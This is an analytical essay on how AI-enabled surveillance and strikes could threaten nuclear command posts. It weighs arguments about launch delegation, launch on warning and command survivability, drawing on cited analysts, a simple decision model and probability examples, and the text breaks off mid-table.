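# AI-assisted strikes on nuclear command posts, and the pressure to delegate launch authority or launch on warning

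## How nuclear command works and why it is a target

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sites, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Since the Cold War, governments have feared a decapitation strike, in which an enemy attacks this system first to kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces. Artificial intelligence has increased that fear because it may help an attacker find leaders and command posts in large amounts of surveillance data. A state that doubts its leaders would survive can give others the authority to launch, fire its weapons as soon as its sensors report an attack, or use them early in a war. Analysts disagree about how dangerous those responses are and whether the threat is as serious as it appears.

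Strikes on nuclear command are feared because an arsenal can survive an attack and still be useless if nobody is left to order its use. Discussion of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, usually focuses on whether the weapons survive. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, notes that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and argues that weaknesses in command undermine this assumption. An attacker might be tempted to target command because the United States has nearly four thousand nuclear weapons in its stockpile but, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, only one person who can legally order the use of any of them.

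An attack on nuclear command can be worth making even if it only partly succeeds. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, US Air Force planners during the Cold War expected the Soviet Union to attack Washington, the telephone network, the power grid and the command centres. They thought the Soviet aim would be to make American retaliation uncoordinated and less devastating than it would be from an undamaged force.

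### From warning to launch

This section uses the American system as its example because it is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of the account of the sequence below comes from Knight-Boyle, who interviewed a former head of US nuclear forces and a former Pentagon nuclear planner.

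The command process begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine, almost as soon as it lights. Ground stations pass the data to the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

Warning crews then assess what they are seeing and report how confident they are. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The crews want evidence from both satellites and radars, officially called "dual phenomenology", because a fault that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar as well. Accounts differ on how firm this rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications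 (NC3)*, write that the system raises an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle thinks the president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch, and might decide to fire before any radar data arrived.

The president makes the decision on a conference call and needs nobody's consent. Officials normally bring more and more senior people onto the call until they reach him, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect him at once. He can pick from a book of prepared strike options, which a military aide carries near him in a briefcase. He can also ask for a new option, but planners would have time to build only a small one. Or he can do nothing until the missiles land.

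The president then reads a code from a card to prove who he is, but this code does not unlock any weapons. The command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending the message takes about a minute.

Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. For missiles in silos, five crews of two officers watch over each squadron of fifty missiles. Any two crews can launch them by turning their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and silo missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines take longer, about fifteen minutes according to Knight-Boyle and twelve according to Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*.

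How much time does all this leave? Flight times from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) and Knight-Boyle's figures for the last steps give a rough budget for a president who wants to fire the silo missiles before the attack arrives:

| | Intercontinental missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired from near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
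| Sending the order | about 1 minute | about 1 minute |
| Firing the silo missiles | about 2 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Left for detection, assessment, conference and decision | about 27 minutes | about 12 minutes |

The president gets only part of the time in the last row. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. NTI, a non-governmental group that works on nuclear risk, estimates that he would have two or three minutes at best to weigh alternatives, once officials have established that an attack is under way and ruled out a false alarm. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different steps as part of the decision. If a president has under ten of the 27 minutes, the other steps take more than 17, but a missile from a nearby submarine allows only 12 minutes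 for everything. The second sensor check, the consultation or the president's deliberation would have to be shortened or skipped.

These limits apply only to a leader who means to fire before impact. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that in other cases leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. But a threat to command can create a deadline even for weapons that would survive the attack. An incoming missile does not endanger a submarine hidden at sea, and its crew could fire next week as well as now. But the crew cannot fire without an order, and the people able to give one may be dead in half an hour.

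### The always/never dilemma

Two demands conflict at every step of that sequence. The weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes "always/never" as a strict requirement on the American system.

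Positive controls make sure an authorised launch happens, and negative controls prevent any other launch. Saltini and colleagues class locks on the weapons, the rule that two people must act together, and the storage of warheads apart from their missiles as negative controls. They class mobile command posts, launch on warning and granting launch authority in advance as positive controls.

Some measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A coded lock stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer whose leader is dead, unless someone has already given him the code. Once he has the code, the lock no longer restrains him. A government that feels safe can favour "never", but it has a reason to shift towards "always" when it starts to fear for its command posts.

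### Who can order a launch when the leader is gone

*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein 2022) sets out five models that North Korea might adopt for retaliating without its leader. The list draws partly on research on other nuclear-armed states, and it works well as a general classification.

In the automatic model, the leader prepares an order in advance and sends it to the forces when he fears that an attack is about to remove him. The order is likely to be crude, such as launching every available weapon at targets chosen beforehand. This model appeals to an autocrat because he shares his authority with no one. But he remains a single point of failure, since a strike that kills him before he sends the order may prevent the launch. A more extreme version, the "dead hand", would trigger the launch if something happened to him. Most of the specialists whom Smith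 and Bernstein interviewed doubted that North Korea could make one work, though Smith and Bernstein did not rule it out.

Devolution passes authority to a named successor. It is the only one of the four basic models that keeps a political leader in charge throughout, and so able to order a cease-fire. Smith and Bernstein question who would give that order under the other models. Devolution needs a successor prepared in advance, who knows the forces, works from a separate command centre and is someone whose orders the crews will accept, so the arrangement cannot stay secret for long. For a dictator, that means naming a potential rival. The successor might also decline to retaliate, to save his own life.

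A leader who delegates still decides himself that nuclear weapons will be used, but leaves officers some discretion over how. This suits a fast-moving war, in which no leader could follow events closely enough to direct each strike. The timing is difficult, because he may be dead before he delegates if he waits too long, but delegating too soon gives up his chance of ending the crisis alive.

Pre-delegation authorizes commanders in advance to launch under set conditions, such as losing contact with the leader. Of the four basic models, it gives the forces the most readiness and flexibility, and an attacker can't prevent a launch by killing one person. It also carries the greatest risk of a mistaken launch, because commanders in the field may have poor information. A missile unit that loses contact, for example, may be unable to tell whether the leader is dead or its radio is jammed. The model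 also requires leaders to trust their officers, and many autocrats don't.

The hybrid model splits the arsenal. Front-line units with short-range weapons get delegated or pre-delegated authority, while the leader keeps the long-range missiles under his own control. That confines the risk to a few elite units. It also makes the whole arrangement more complicated, and if the regime began to collapse, rival factions could each end up with nuclear weapons. (North Korea's own choice, as the same two authors read its 2022 nuclear law in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, came closest to the automatic model.)

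The five models differ in how well they would cope with a strike that came without warning, though their labels don't make this clear. Delegation fails because the leader never gets to make his decision. The automatic model also fails unless it includes a dead hand. Pre-delegation works only if it is already in force, and Smith and Bernstein expect a leader to grant it at the outset of a crisis rather than day to day. Devolution works if the successor was somewhere else at the time. A leader who thinks an enemy could find and kill him without warning therefore has a reason to keep permanently in force arrangements he would otherwise reserve for emergencies.

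### When to launch

A state can also change when it fires. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Riding out an attack means waiting until the missiles have landed before deciding whether to retaliate.

"Launch under attack" falls between the two, and writers use it inconsistently. NTI applies the term to firing US missiles after Russian ones have taken off but before they destroy their targets, which is the same as launch on warning. Other writers reserve it for a launch after a second kind of sensor has confirmed the attack, or after the first warheads have exploded. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) adds another variant, "launch-on-attack". What the leader knows when giving the order is therefore a better guide than the label. A nuclear explosion on the country's own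 territory is harder to mistake than a sensor report, which can be false, but the explosion does not by itself show who is responsible or how many more weapons are coming.

Riding out an attack removes the danger of answering a false alarm, but not all of the pressure to respond quickly. When Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, Chambers, Warden and colleagues recorded that some people feared a launch on false warning, while others feared that even after a real nuclear strike the United States would feel pressed to respond quickly and would miscalculate.

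Riding out an attack also requires command to survive, so the safety of command posts affects crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or rushing to launch during a crisis. A government can wait if it is confident that it could still give orders the next day, but if it expects to lose its leaders in the first half-hour, it has a reason to launch quickly. An enemy who knows this has a reason to hurry too.

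Command arrangements that make a crisis more stable can also make crises more likely. Smith and Bernstein suggest that an all-or-nothing automatic system would give both sides reasons to strike first once a crisis began, but the prospect of this might make North Korea more careful about starting one. A secure line of succession could calm a crisis but embolden the regime to provoke one. Smith and Bernstein present both effects as possibilities rather than findings.

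### Hardening, mobility and duplication

The remaining option is to make command harder to destroy, which would let a state keep its launch rules unchanged. There are three basic methods, and most states that can afford to combine them do.

Hardening means building a site or device to withstand an attack. Examples include the bunker under the White House, the US military's hardened communications satellites, and electronics that can survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. A bunker can't move, so once an enemy has found it, its safety depends on how much rock and concrete lie above it and on the weapons the enemy can use against it.

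Mobility makes a command post hard to find. The United States keeps four E-4B aircraft, converted Boeing 747s that can take over from the Pentagon's command centre. It also has a fleet of E-6B aircraft that can relay orders to submarines and launch silo missiles from the air, a practice that goes back to the Cold War. Sources disagree on how ready the E-4Bs are. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The difference matters because an aircraft on a runway survives only if the warning arrives in time and someone acts on it. Mobile posts also have to communicate, and a transmission can give away their position.

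Duplication means having more nodes than an enemy can destroy. The E-4B aircraft backs up the Pentagon command centre, and the E-6B backs up the one in Omaha. Submarines can receive orders from about ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world, or from aircraft if those transmitters are gone. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force, who argued for going much further by asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if he spread nuclear command across 400 of them. More satellites would not help, however, if the president did not survive to use them.

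The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising the American nuclear command system would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Few other nuclear states could spend on that scale. Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently question whether the system's communications would survive an attack.

Cost also pushes states to share equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. Saltini and colleagues cite a US government finding that most American NC3 systems support both. This sharing of sites, sensors or links is usually called entanglement, and it means that an attack on one kind of force also harms the other. An enemy who bombs a radar or jams a satellite to win a conventional battle may also disable systems that nuclear command depends on, intentionally or not. The government under attack would have to guess the enemy's purpose, possibly with fewer working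 sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials have said they would regard an attack on these assets as highly escalatory.

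## The view that threatened command posts make nuclear war more likely

Some analysts think that exposed command systems could cause a nuclear war that neither side wants. An attacker needs far fewer weapons to cut a government off from its arsenal than to destroy the arsenal. Both governments know this, so in a bad enough crisis each has a reason to act before it loses the ability to command its forces. Precautions such as delegating launch authority or preparing to launch on warning raise the chance of a mistaken or unauthorised launch, and can look to the enemy like preparations for an attack.

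### The Cold War argument

John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, made this case in his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*. He wrote that decapitation, however slight its chance of success, was "probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war" (quoted in CSBA's *The Three-Body Problem*). Neither superpower could hope to destroy all of the other's weapons, but either might hope to prevent the other from ordering their use.

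Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, wrote that an attack using between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could incapacitate the other's command system, and that 1 percent was probably enough. He gave the range as a summary of existing estimates and did not show the calculation.

Steinbruner thought that parity forced leaders on both sides to try to avoid war, but that a threat to their command gave them a powerful incentive to start it once they judged it unavoidable. A government in a severe crisis would feel both pressures at once. He therefore expected deterrence to be prone to fail suddenly, at a point nobody could predict.

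Steinbruner also doubted that leaders could control how their forces moved from "never" towards "always" in a crisis. Formal alert procedures govern part of that shift, but the rest depends on how local commanders respond to their own circumstances. He thought no one could know the full effects in advance.

The American nuclear alert of 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, shows what he meant. According to Steinbruner, the officials who ordered it intended a secret diplomatic signal and did not realise that an American alert can't be kept from the public. Bruce Blair, later a well-known researcher on nuclear command, was on duty in an underground launch centre in Montana that night. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls taking out the launch keys, strapping himself into his chair and waiting for the order to fire. The diplomatic signal had launch crews preparing for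 war. Steinbruner conceded that lapses of control in 1973, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, did no serious harm and may have helped to settle matters. These cases are evidence that control slips in a crisis, but not that such lapses lead to war.

In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair traced three decades of attempts to strengthen the American system with new procedures and back-up communications, and described the weaknesses that remained. In his later article, he estimated that a few dozen well-aimed warheads could cripple it. That is even lower than Steinbruner's figure of 1 percent, which would be about a hundred of the roughly ten thousand long-range warheads each superpower had in the mid-1980s.

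Blair had seen some of the weaknesses himself. Blast could destroy all of his squadron's launch centres, and an attack would probably cut their links to higher command. The best hope was Looking Glass, a command post that the air force kept in the air around the clock. Its main long-range antenna was a three-mile wire that tended to jam as it unspooled from the back of the aircraft. While Blair was a support officer for the aircraft, studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would ruin its electronics and leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Engineers later protected command aircraft against the pulse, but Blair thought in 2020 that the command network would still collapse within minutes, or hours at most, while the submarines it served could last for months.

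Other specialists were less pessimistic. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* judges that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s came from Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who expected massive, though perhaps less coherent, retaliation after a Soviet first strike. Carter and Blair differed partly over what command had to do. A single order to fire everything is much easier to get through than the series of orders, spread over two days, that Blair's crews rehearsed. But Blair also thought it unlikely that the president or any lawful successor would survive to send even one order, which contradicts Carter's view.

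The argument can hold however this dispute is settled, because it depends on what leaders fear. Blair expected that, on the brink of war, American leaders would recoil from letting the enemy strike first, while the enemy's leaders would be tempted to strike first. He called the two American remedies, pre-delegation and launch on warning, "mal-adaptations" because each reduced the danger of decapitation but created other dangers.

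### Accuracy and sensing

Blair and Steinbruner wrote about two superpowers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have since argued that technology is making every country's nuclear forces easier to destroy. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) summarises their joint work and applies it to nuclear command.

Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely defeated hardening, at least for a target whose location the attacker knows. Submarine missiles were once too inaccurate to use against hardened sites, and became able to destroy them when the United States deployed the Trident II from the 1990s. A newer fuze, which corrects for part of an aiming error by changing the height at which the warhead explodes, then made the smaller and more numerous American submarine warheads effective against such targets too. Press thinks that the most important effect is still to come,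 as states deploy large numbers of accurate long-range conventional weapons that can destroy hardened sites. (Very deep bunkers are a separate problem, on which the strikes on Iran are the main evidence.)

Better sensors are making forces harder to hide. Drones and unattended ground sensors now add continuous observation to the snapshots that satellites take from low orbit. Sensors also pick up more kinds of signal in finer detail, and computers process the data faster. Press includes artificial intelligence among these advances because it helps sort the data and identify targets. He adds that finding concealed forces, particularly mobile ones, remains a major challenge.

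Lieber and Press built their models around missiles, submarines and bombers. Press calls this choice conservative because real war plans probably target command heavily, but says it also drew attention away from what may be the most vulnerable part of the system. Their calculations therefore don't directly test his claim about command, which he has to argue for separately.

### Why command may be easier to attack than the weapons

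Press counts about 500 sites that an attacker would have to hit to destroy American nuclear weapons before launch: some 450 silos, a few dozen launch control centres, at least three airfields, two submarine bases and several warhead stores. He estimates that even the United States, with all its back-ups, probably has only a few dozen critical command nodes.

Press's figure of a few dozen "critical" nodes covers only those whose loss would matter most. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate command systems, so the figure depends on the judgement that the others could not take over. Some of the most important nodes are also aircraft, which an attacker would have to find before striking them.

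Poorer states have fewer nodes and less money to protect them. Press notes that even the Soviet Union struggled to protect its missile submarines from American tracking, and infers that the small mobile command posts of weaker states may be more vulnerable.

He then argues that delay alone would help a disarming strike, since some weapons could hold up the victim's warning, decision or orders while others destroyed the missiles. Blair's minute-by-minute account of an American launch on warning suggests that eight minutes might be enough. In it, the first American silo missiles leave 22 minutes after the Russian launch, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30, so an eight-minute delay would keep the whole silo force on the ground until the warheads began to arrive.

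This makes even a small attack on command alarming, since the victim may take it for the start of a disarming strike. The victim may respond by dispersing its missiles, but dispersal protects them only if someone outside the capital can also launch them. Otherwise, an enemy could still prevent a launch by killing the leaders. Dispersal therefore tends to bring delegated launch capability, which increases the risk of unauthorised use. An enemy that sees missiles leave their bases and emergency radio networks come on the air may also conclude that a launch is near and strike first.

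### How a conventional war could set this off

This danger can arise even if the enemy plans no nuclear attack. Press observes that almost every major American military operation since 1991 has opened with intense air and missile strikes on air defence radars, military communications and leaders, to stop the other side from seeing what is happening or coordinating a response. The same campaign against a nuclear-armed state would threaten its nuclear command. Strikes may hit a radar or communications link that conventional and nuclear forces share. Intelligence officers may mistake what a site is for, or a strike on a purely conventional network may have unforeseen knock-on effects. The senior officers and politicians in a leadership bunker may also control the nuclear weapons, in which case killing them is a decapitation strike whatever the attacker intended.

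James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the point about shared systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He described three ways a conventional attack on command systems could lead to nuclear use. The attacked state may misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It may recognize that the attack is conventional, but fear that it will soon be unable to use its nuclear weapons. Or it may plan to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying some enemy missiles and intercepting the rest, and fear that losing its sensors will soon make this impossible.

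Acton's argument applies to the United States as well as to its weaker opponents. American early-warning satellites also detect conventional missiles and help direct defences against them, so China or Russia would have an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites in a regional war. The United States would then lose part of its nuclear warning system during a conflict with a nuclear power. Even a state that could easily ride out a nuclear attack might respond dangerously to that loss.

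The missions a state gives its nuclear weapons also affect how much damage to its command system it can tolerate. A government that wants only to punish a nuclear attack needs to get one simple order through to its forces. Press argues that Russia, Pakistan and North Korea need their command systems to do much more, because they rely on limited nuclear use to stop a conventional war if they are losing it. To do this after days or weeks of bombing, a government has to know whether the enemy has crossed its red lines, where the targets are and which of its own weapons are left. It has to plan a small strike, send the order, find out what the strike did and still be able to negotiate. A state could lose the ability to do these things long before it lost the ability to retaliate. Press therefore defines stability more strictly than most writers do, as confidence that a state could still carry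 out whatever nuclear operations are essential to it.

Press concludes that it would be surprising if a major conventional war in Korea did *not* go nuclear. This bold forecast rests on deduction, because the states that the United States has bombed in this way had no nuclear weapons. Nobody has seen how a nuclear-armed government behaves as its radars and bunkers are destroyed. Such a government might be less willing to escalate against an enemy who could destroy it in return. Press explains why its leaders would be under pressure to take risks, but he can't show how that pressure would compare with their fear of the consequences.

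### What AI adds to the argument

Writers on AI mostly add one link to this chain, between better technology and a government's loss of confidence in its forces. Shanahan, a retired American general, describes the widespread use of AI to find and continuously track other states' nuclear forces as especially destabilising. If an adversary could reliably locate a state's mobile missile launchers or submerged submarines, the state would be less confident that it could retaliate, and the incentives for a pre-emptive strike would grow. He thinks the problem would be worse if a state combined such tracking with automated decisions or launches.

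In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that a state with a smaller or less advanced arsenal might respond to this loss of confidence by diversifying its forces, launching on warning or striking first. They cite a Tsinghua University study that describes China and Russia as increasingly worried about American tracking of mobile launchers, and a British parliamentary committee that thought AI could make a nuclear-armed adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. These sources show that people are worried, which matters because the argument is about fear, but they don't show that the tracking works.

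Shanahan's scenario is about weapons, and he does not mention command posts. It is reasonable to infer that his argument also applies to mobile command posts, since they too are vehicles that have to hide. Su and colleagues do discuss attacks on command, chiefly with non-nuclear weapons. They write that AI can strengthen cyber operations against command networks, and that AI-guided drones from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025.

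Su and colleagues take their most vivid case from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

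The case fits Press's argument well because it involved a conventional strike near nuclear command, with almost no time to interpret it. It is weaker evidence about AI, since a fast missile with older guidance, launched from a neighboring country, would have left Pakistan about as little time. Pakistan also did not use nuclear weapons, and a ceasefire soon followed. The adviser had reason to stress the danger, since Pakistan relies on the fear of escalation to restrain India.

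Su and colleagues say that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning projects that would make launch on warning workable. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, but that the mere perception of such a plan could be destabilising. If he is right, AI could affect launch postures before anyone has proved that it can find a hidden command post.

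### When launching on warning looks better than waiting

A simple model shows how the safety of command could affect a decision to launch. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that sensors report incoming missiles, and that the leader must either launch now or ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Let

- p be the chance that the warning is real,
- s be the chance that somebody can still order retaliation after riding out the attack,
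- V be the value the leader places on retaliating, and
- C be the cost of launching on a false alarm.

If the attack is real, launching now secures retaliation, worth V. Waiting secures it only with probability s, so waiting is worth sV on average. Launching therefore gains (1 − s)V when the warning is real, and costs C when it is false. Weighting each by its probability, launching looks better when

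p(1 − s)V > (1 − p)C.

Rearranged, this means that the odds of a real attack, p/(1 − p), must be greater than (C/V)/(1 − s). Suppose the leader regards a launch on a false alarm as ten times as bad as retaliation is good, so that C/V = 10. If command is fairly safe, with s = 0.9, the odds must be better than 100 to 1, which means p must be above about 99.0%. If s falls to 0.3, the required odds fall to about 14 to 1, and p must be above about 93.5%. The chance of launching by mistake that the leader would accept therefore rises from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15.

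How good would the warning have to be to make a leader that sure? It depends on what he believed before the alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the sensor readings would be in a real attack than without one. Suppose that at the moment of an alarm the prior chance of attack is one in a million in peacetime and one in a hundred in a severe crisis. The evidence then has to be at least this strong:

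| | Safer command (s = 0.9) | Exposed command (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Required chance that the warning is real | about 99.0% | about 93.5% |
| Strength of evidence needed in peacetime | about 100 million to 1 | about 14 million to 1 |
| Strength of evidence needed in a crisis | about 9,900 to 1 | about 1,400 to 1 |

In peacetime, an alarm with a strength of 5,000 to 1 raises the chance of a real attack to only about 0.5%, and both leaders wait. In the crisis, the same alarm raises the chance to about 98%. The leader with safer command still waits, but the leader with exposed command launches, despite a chance of about 2% that there is no attack.

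Exposed command cuts the evidence needed by a factor of seven, but the move from peacetime to crisis cuts it by about ten thousand. With these numbers, what leaders already believe matters far more than how exposed their command is. This supports Blair's warning that leaders expecting an imminent strike are inclined to believe the alarm. It also suggests why conventional attacks on command worry Press and Acton so much. Bombing radars and leadership sites both reduces s and makes a nuclear attack seem more likely.

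AI could increase or reduce the danger. If it helps an enemy find command posts, it lowers s. Su and colleagues think it could improve warning, which could strengthen the evidence and give leaders more time, but they also warn of false positives. Shared software could also weaken the evidence. If two sensors' errors are independent and each sensor provides evidence of 100 to 1, together they provide 10,000 to 1. But if one program interprets the data from both, a single fault may distort both readings, and the combined figure could be far lower.

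The model assumes that a launch on warning succeeds, although Blair doubts that there would be time, especially if missiles came from submarines near the coast. If the launch had only an even chance of succeeding, the required p at s = 0.3 would rise from 93.5% to about 98%. If launching now were less likely to succeed than waiting, it would never be the better choice. The model also leaves out the possibility that a hurried launch is a terrible decision even when the warning is true. Blair reports, citing a general who was present, that President Jimmy Carter once responded in an exercise to a limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would fire everything it had held back.

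The model also treats launching on warning as the only alternative to waiting. A leader could instead pre-delegate authority, which raises s and so makes waiting more attractive, or strike before any warning arrived, which was Steinbruner's main fear. It also holds the enemy's behaviour fixed, though an enemy who expects a launch on warning might be more reluctant to attack, or might attack sooner.

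The largest omission is the option never to retaliate. The calculation assumes that a leader under attack would still see some value in retaliation. The threat of it may have been very valuable beforehand, but by then it has failed to deter the attack, and carrying it out would kill millions of people without bringing back anyone at home. A leader might still hope to destroy missiles that the enemy had kept in reserve. If he valued retaliation at only a thousandth of the harm of a mistaken launch, he would need to be about 99.9% sure the attack was real before launching, even with s at 0.3. If he saw no value in it, no warning would justify launching, however exposed his command posts were.

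## The view that command survives and uncertainty restrains leaders

Several analysts doubt that technology is making command posts easier to find and destroy, as warnings about AI-assisted strikes assume. They think a government can usually hide or protect its command more cheaply than an enemy can defeat those measures, and that AI will help with hiding as well as finding. They also doubt that a leader would risk his country on an attack that nobody could rehearse. If they are right, most nuclear states have little reason to loosen their control of launch authority.

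### Hiding may be cheaper than finding

Satellites are the obvious way to search for command posts deep inside another country, but those with ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. These conditions hold about 30% of the time over land, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for four American nuclear bases and found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 hours of that year.

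Radar works at night and through cloud, and it is getting much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. The fleet would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each. Each has roughly a hundredth of the search capacity of one of the larger satellites, so about 2,100 of them would match the fleet, for perhaps $10–21 billion. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

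The case that command posts can stay hidden therefore rests mostly on how hard they are to recognize. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran note that a mobile command post could use the same disguise, and that no one could have picked out the Soviet launchers from hundreds of thousands of other lorries, even with the sharpest satellite images. They think generative AI could hide a command post's radio traffic among false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and that hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

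In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani said that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough in her view to survive a direct nuclear hit. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, added that AI would make little difference to such a bunker, because finding it was never the main obstacle to destroying it.

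### Deception and the limits of data

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, goes further and argues that AI could make it harder to tell what is happening in a war. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) describes a method in which one program generates fakes, another tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. The method can produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate the heat, radar or radio signals of a military target.

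The hider has better data than the seeker. It can train its system on complete records of its own vehicles and routines, while the seeker has only what it can observe, some of which the hider may have planted. Geist and Blumenthal call the resulting systems "fog of war machines". Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI as already in use to create false radar, heat and sound signatures. That shows the idea is practical, though not that the fakes would fool a well-equipped enemy.

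Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, and the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin explains its two main steps in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). One is that extra data may not help if some of it is false. To decide which reports to trust, an analyst needs a theory that comes from outside the reports.

The other step concerns the amount of computation. Many arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings, and a program has to work out which one is real. If each of 40 contacts might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion combinations. More data can rule some out, but it also has to be reconciled with everything else, and Geist argues that this work can grow faster than any computer can handle.

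Lin qualifies this by noting that the proofs of difficulty apply to the worst cases, that real battlefields may be easier, and that approximate answers can take far less computing. An approximate answer may be enough for a general who wants to destroy most of the tanks in a valley, but it is less useful against a nuclear power, which will try to create hard cases and may retaliate from a single command post that the attacker missed. Winter-Levy, who shares Geist's general view, was unwilling to say that even extremely advanced AI would fail to solve the problem.

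### Hitting everything at once

Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would have to destroy as much as possible of every part of the command system, at the same time and with almost no warning. In a rough calculation with 30 critical nodes, in line with Press's estimate of a few dozen for the United States, and attacks that succeed or fail independently, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each node has only a 21% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a success rate above 99.6% for each node.

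The attacker could not test these odds either. Winter-Levy points out that testing malicious software on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, built from what little it knew about a closely guarded system. Fetter and Sankaran add that states may keep their full set of decoys and disguises out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software would first be used against them in war.

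Press's point that a short delay may be enough weakens this reasoning. The point about rehearsal is also weaker in the war that worries Press most. Fetter and Sankaran concede that an attacker might learn to see through countermeasures during a long conventional conflict, and a state that has endured weeks of bombing may have revealed most of its countermeasures.

### How damage spreads through a network

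The calculation for 30 nodes also assumed that they fail independently, but they may not. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the effect of a cyberattack depends on the shape of the network it hits. If a network has many small nodes and several routes between them, messages can go around the damage. The internet, for example, keeps working after losing a very large number of nodes at random. But if everything passes through a few hubs, which are nodes with many links, the loss of one can disable the rest.

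Suppose a command post reaches its missiles through a single relay, and an attack has a 5% chance of disabling it. With three relays that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 1 in 8,000. If the three share a component with a hidden flaw, and the attacker has a 1% chance of knowing about it, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 100. Schneider warns about such shared parts, including semiconductors and satellite navigation.

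Centralised networks have real advantages. They are faster, cheaper and easier to control. Dispersed networks survive damage better but cost more, and their complexity creates its own risks. Schneider expects the danger to differ according to the network's shape and whether conventional forces share it:

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use, after a conventional attack hits a shared hub | Highest risk of accidental use, because the system is hard to understand |
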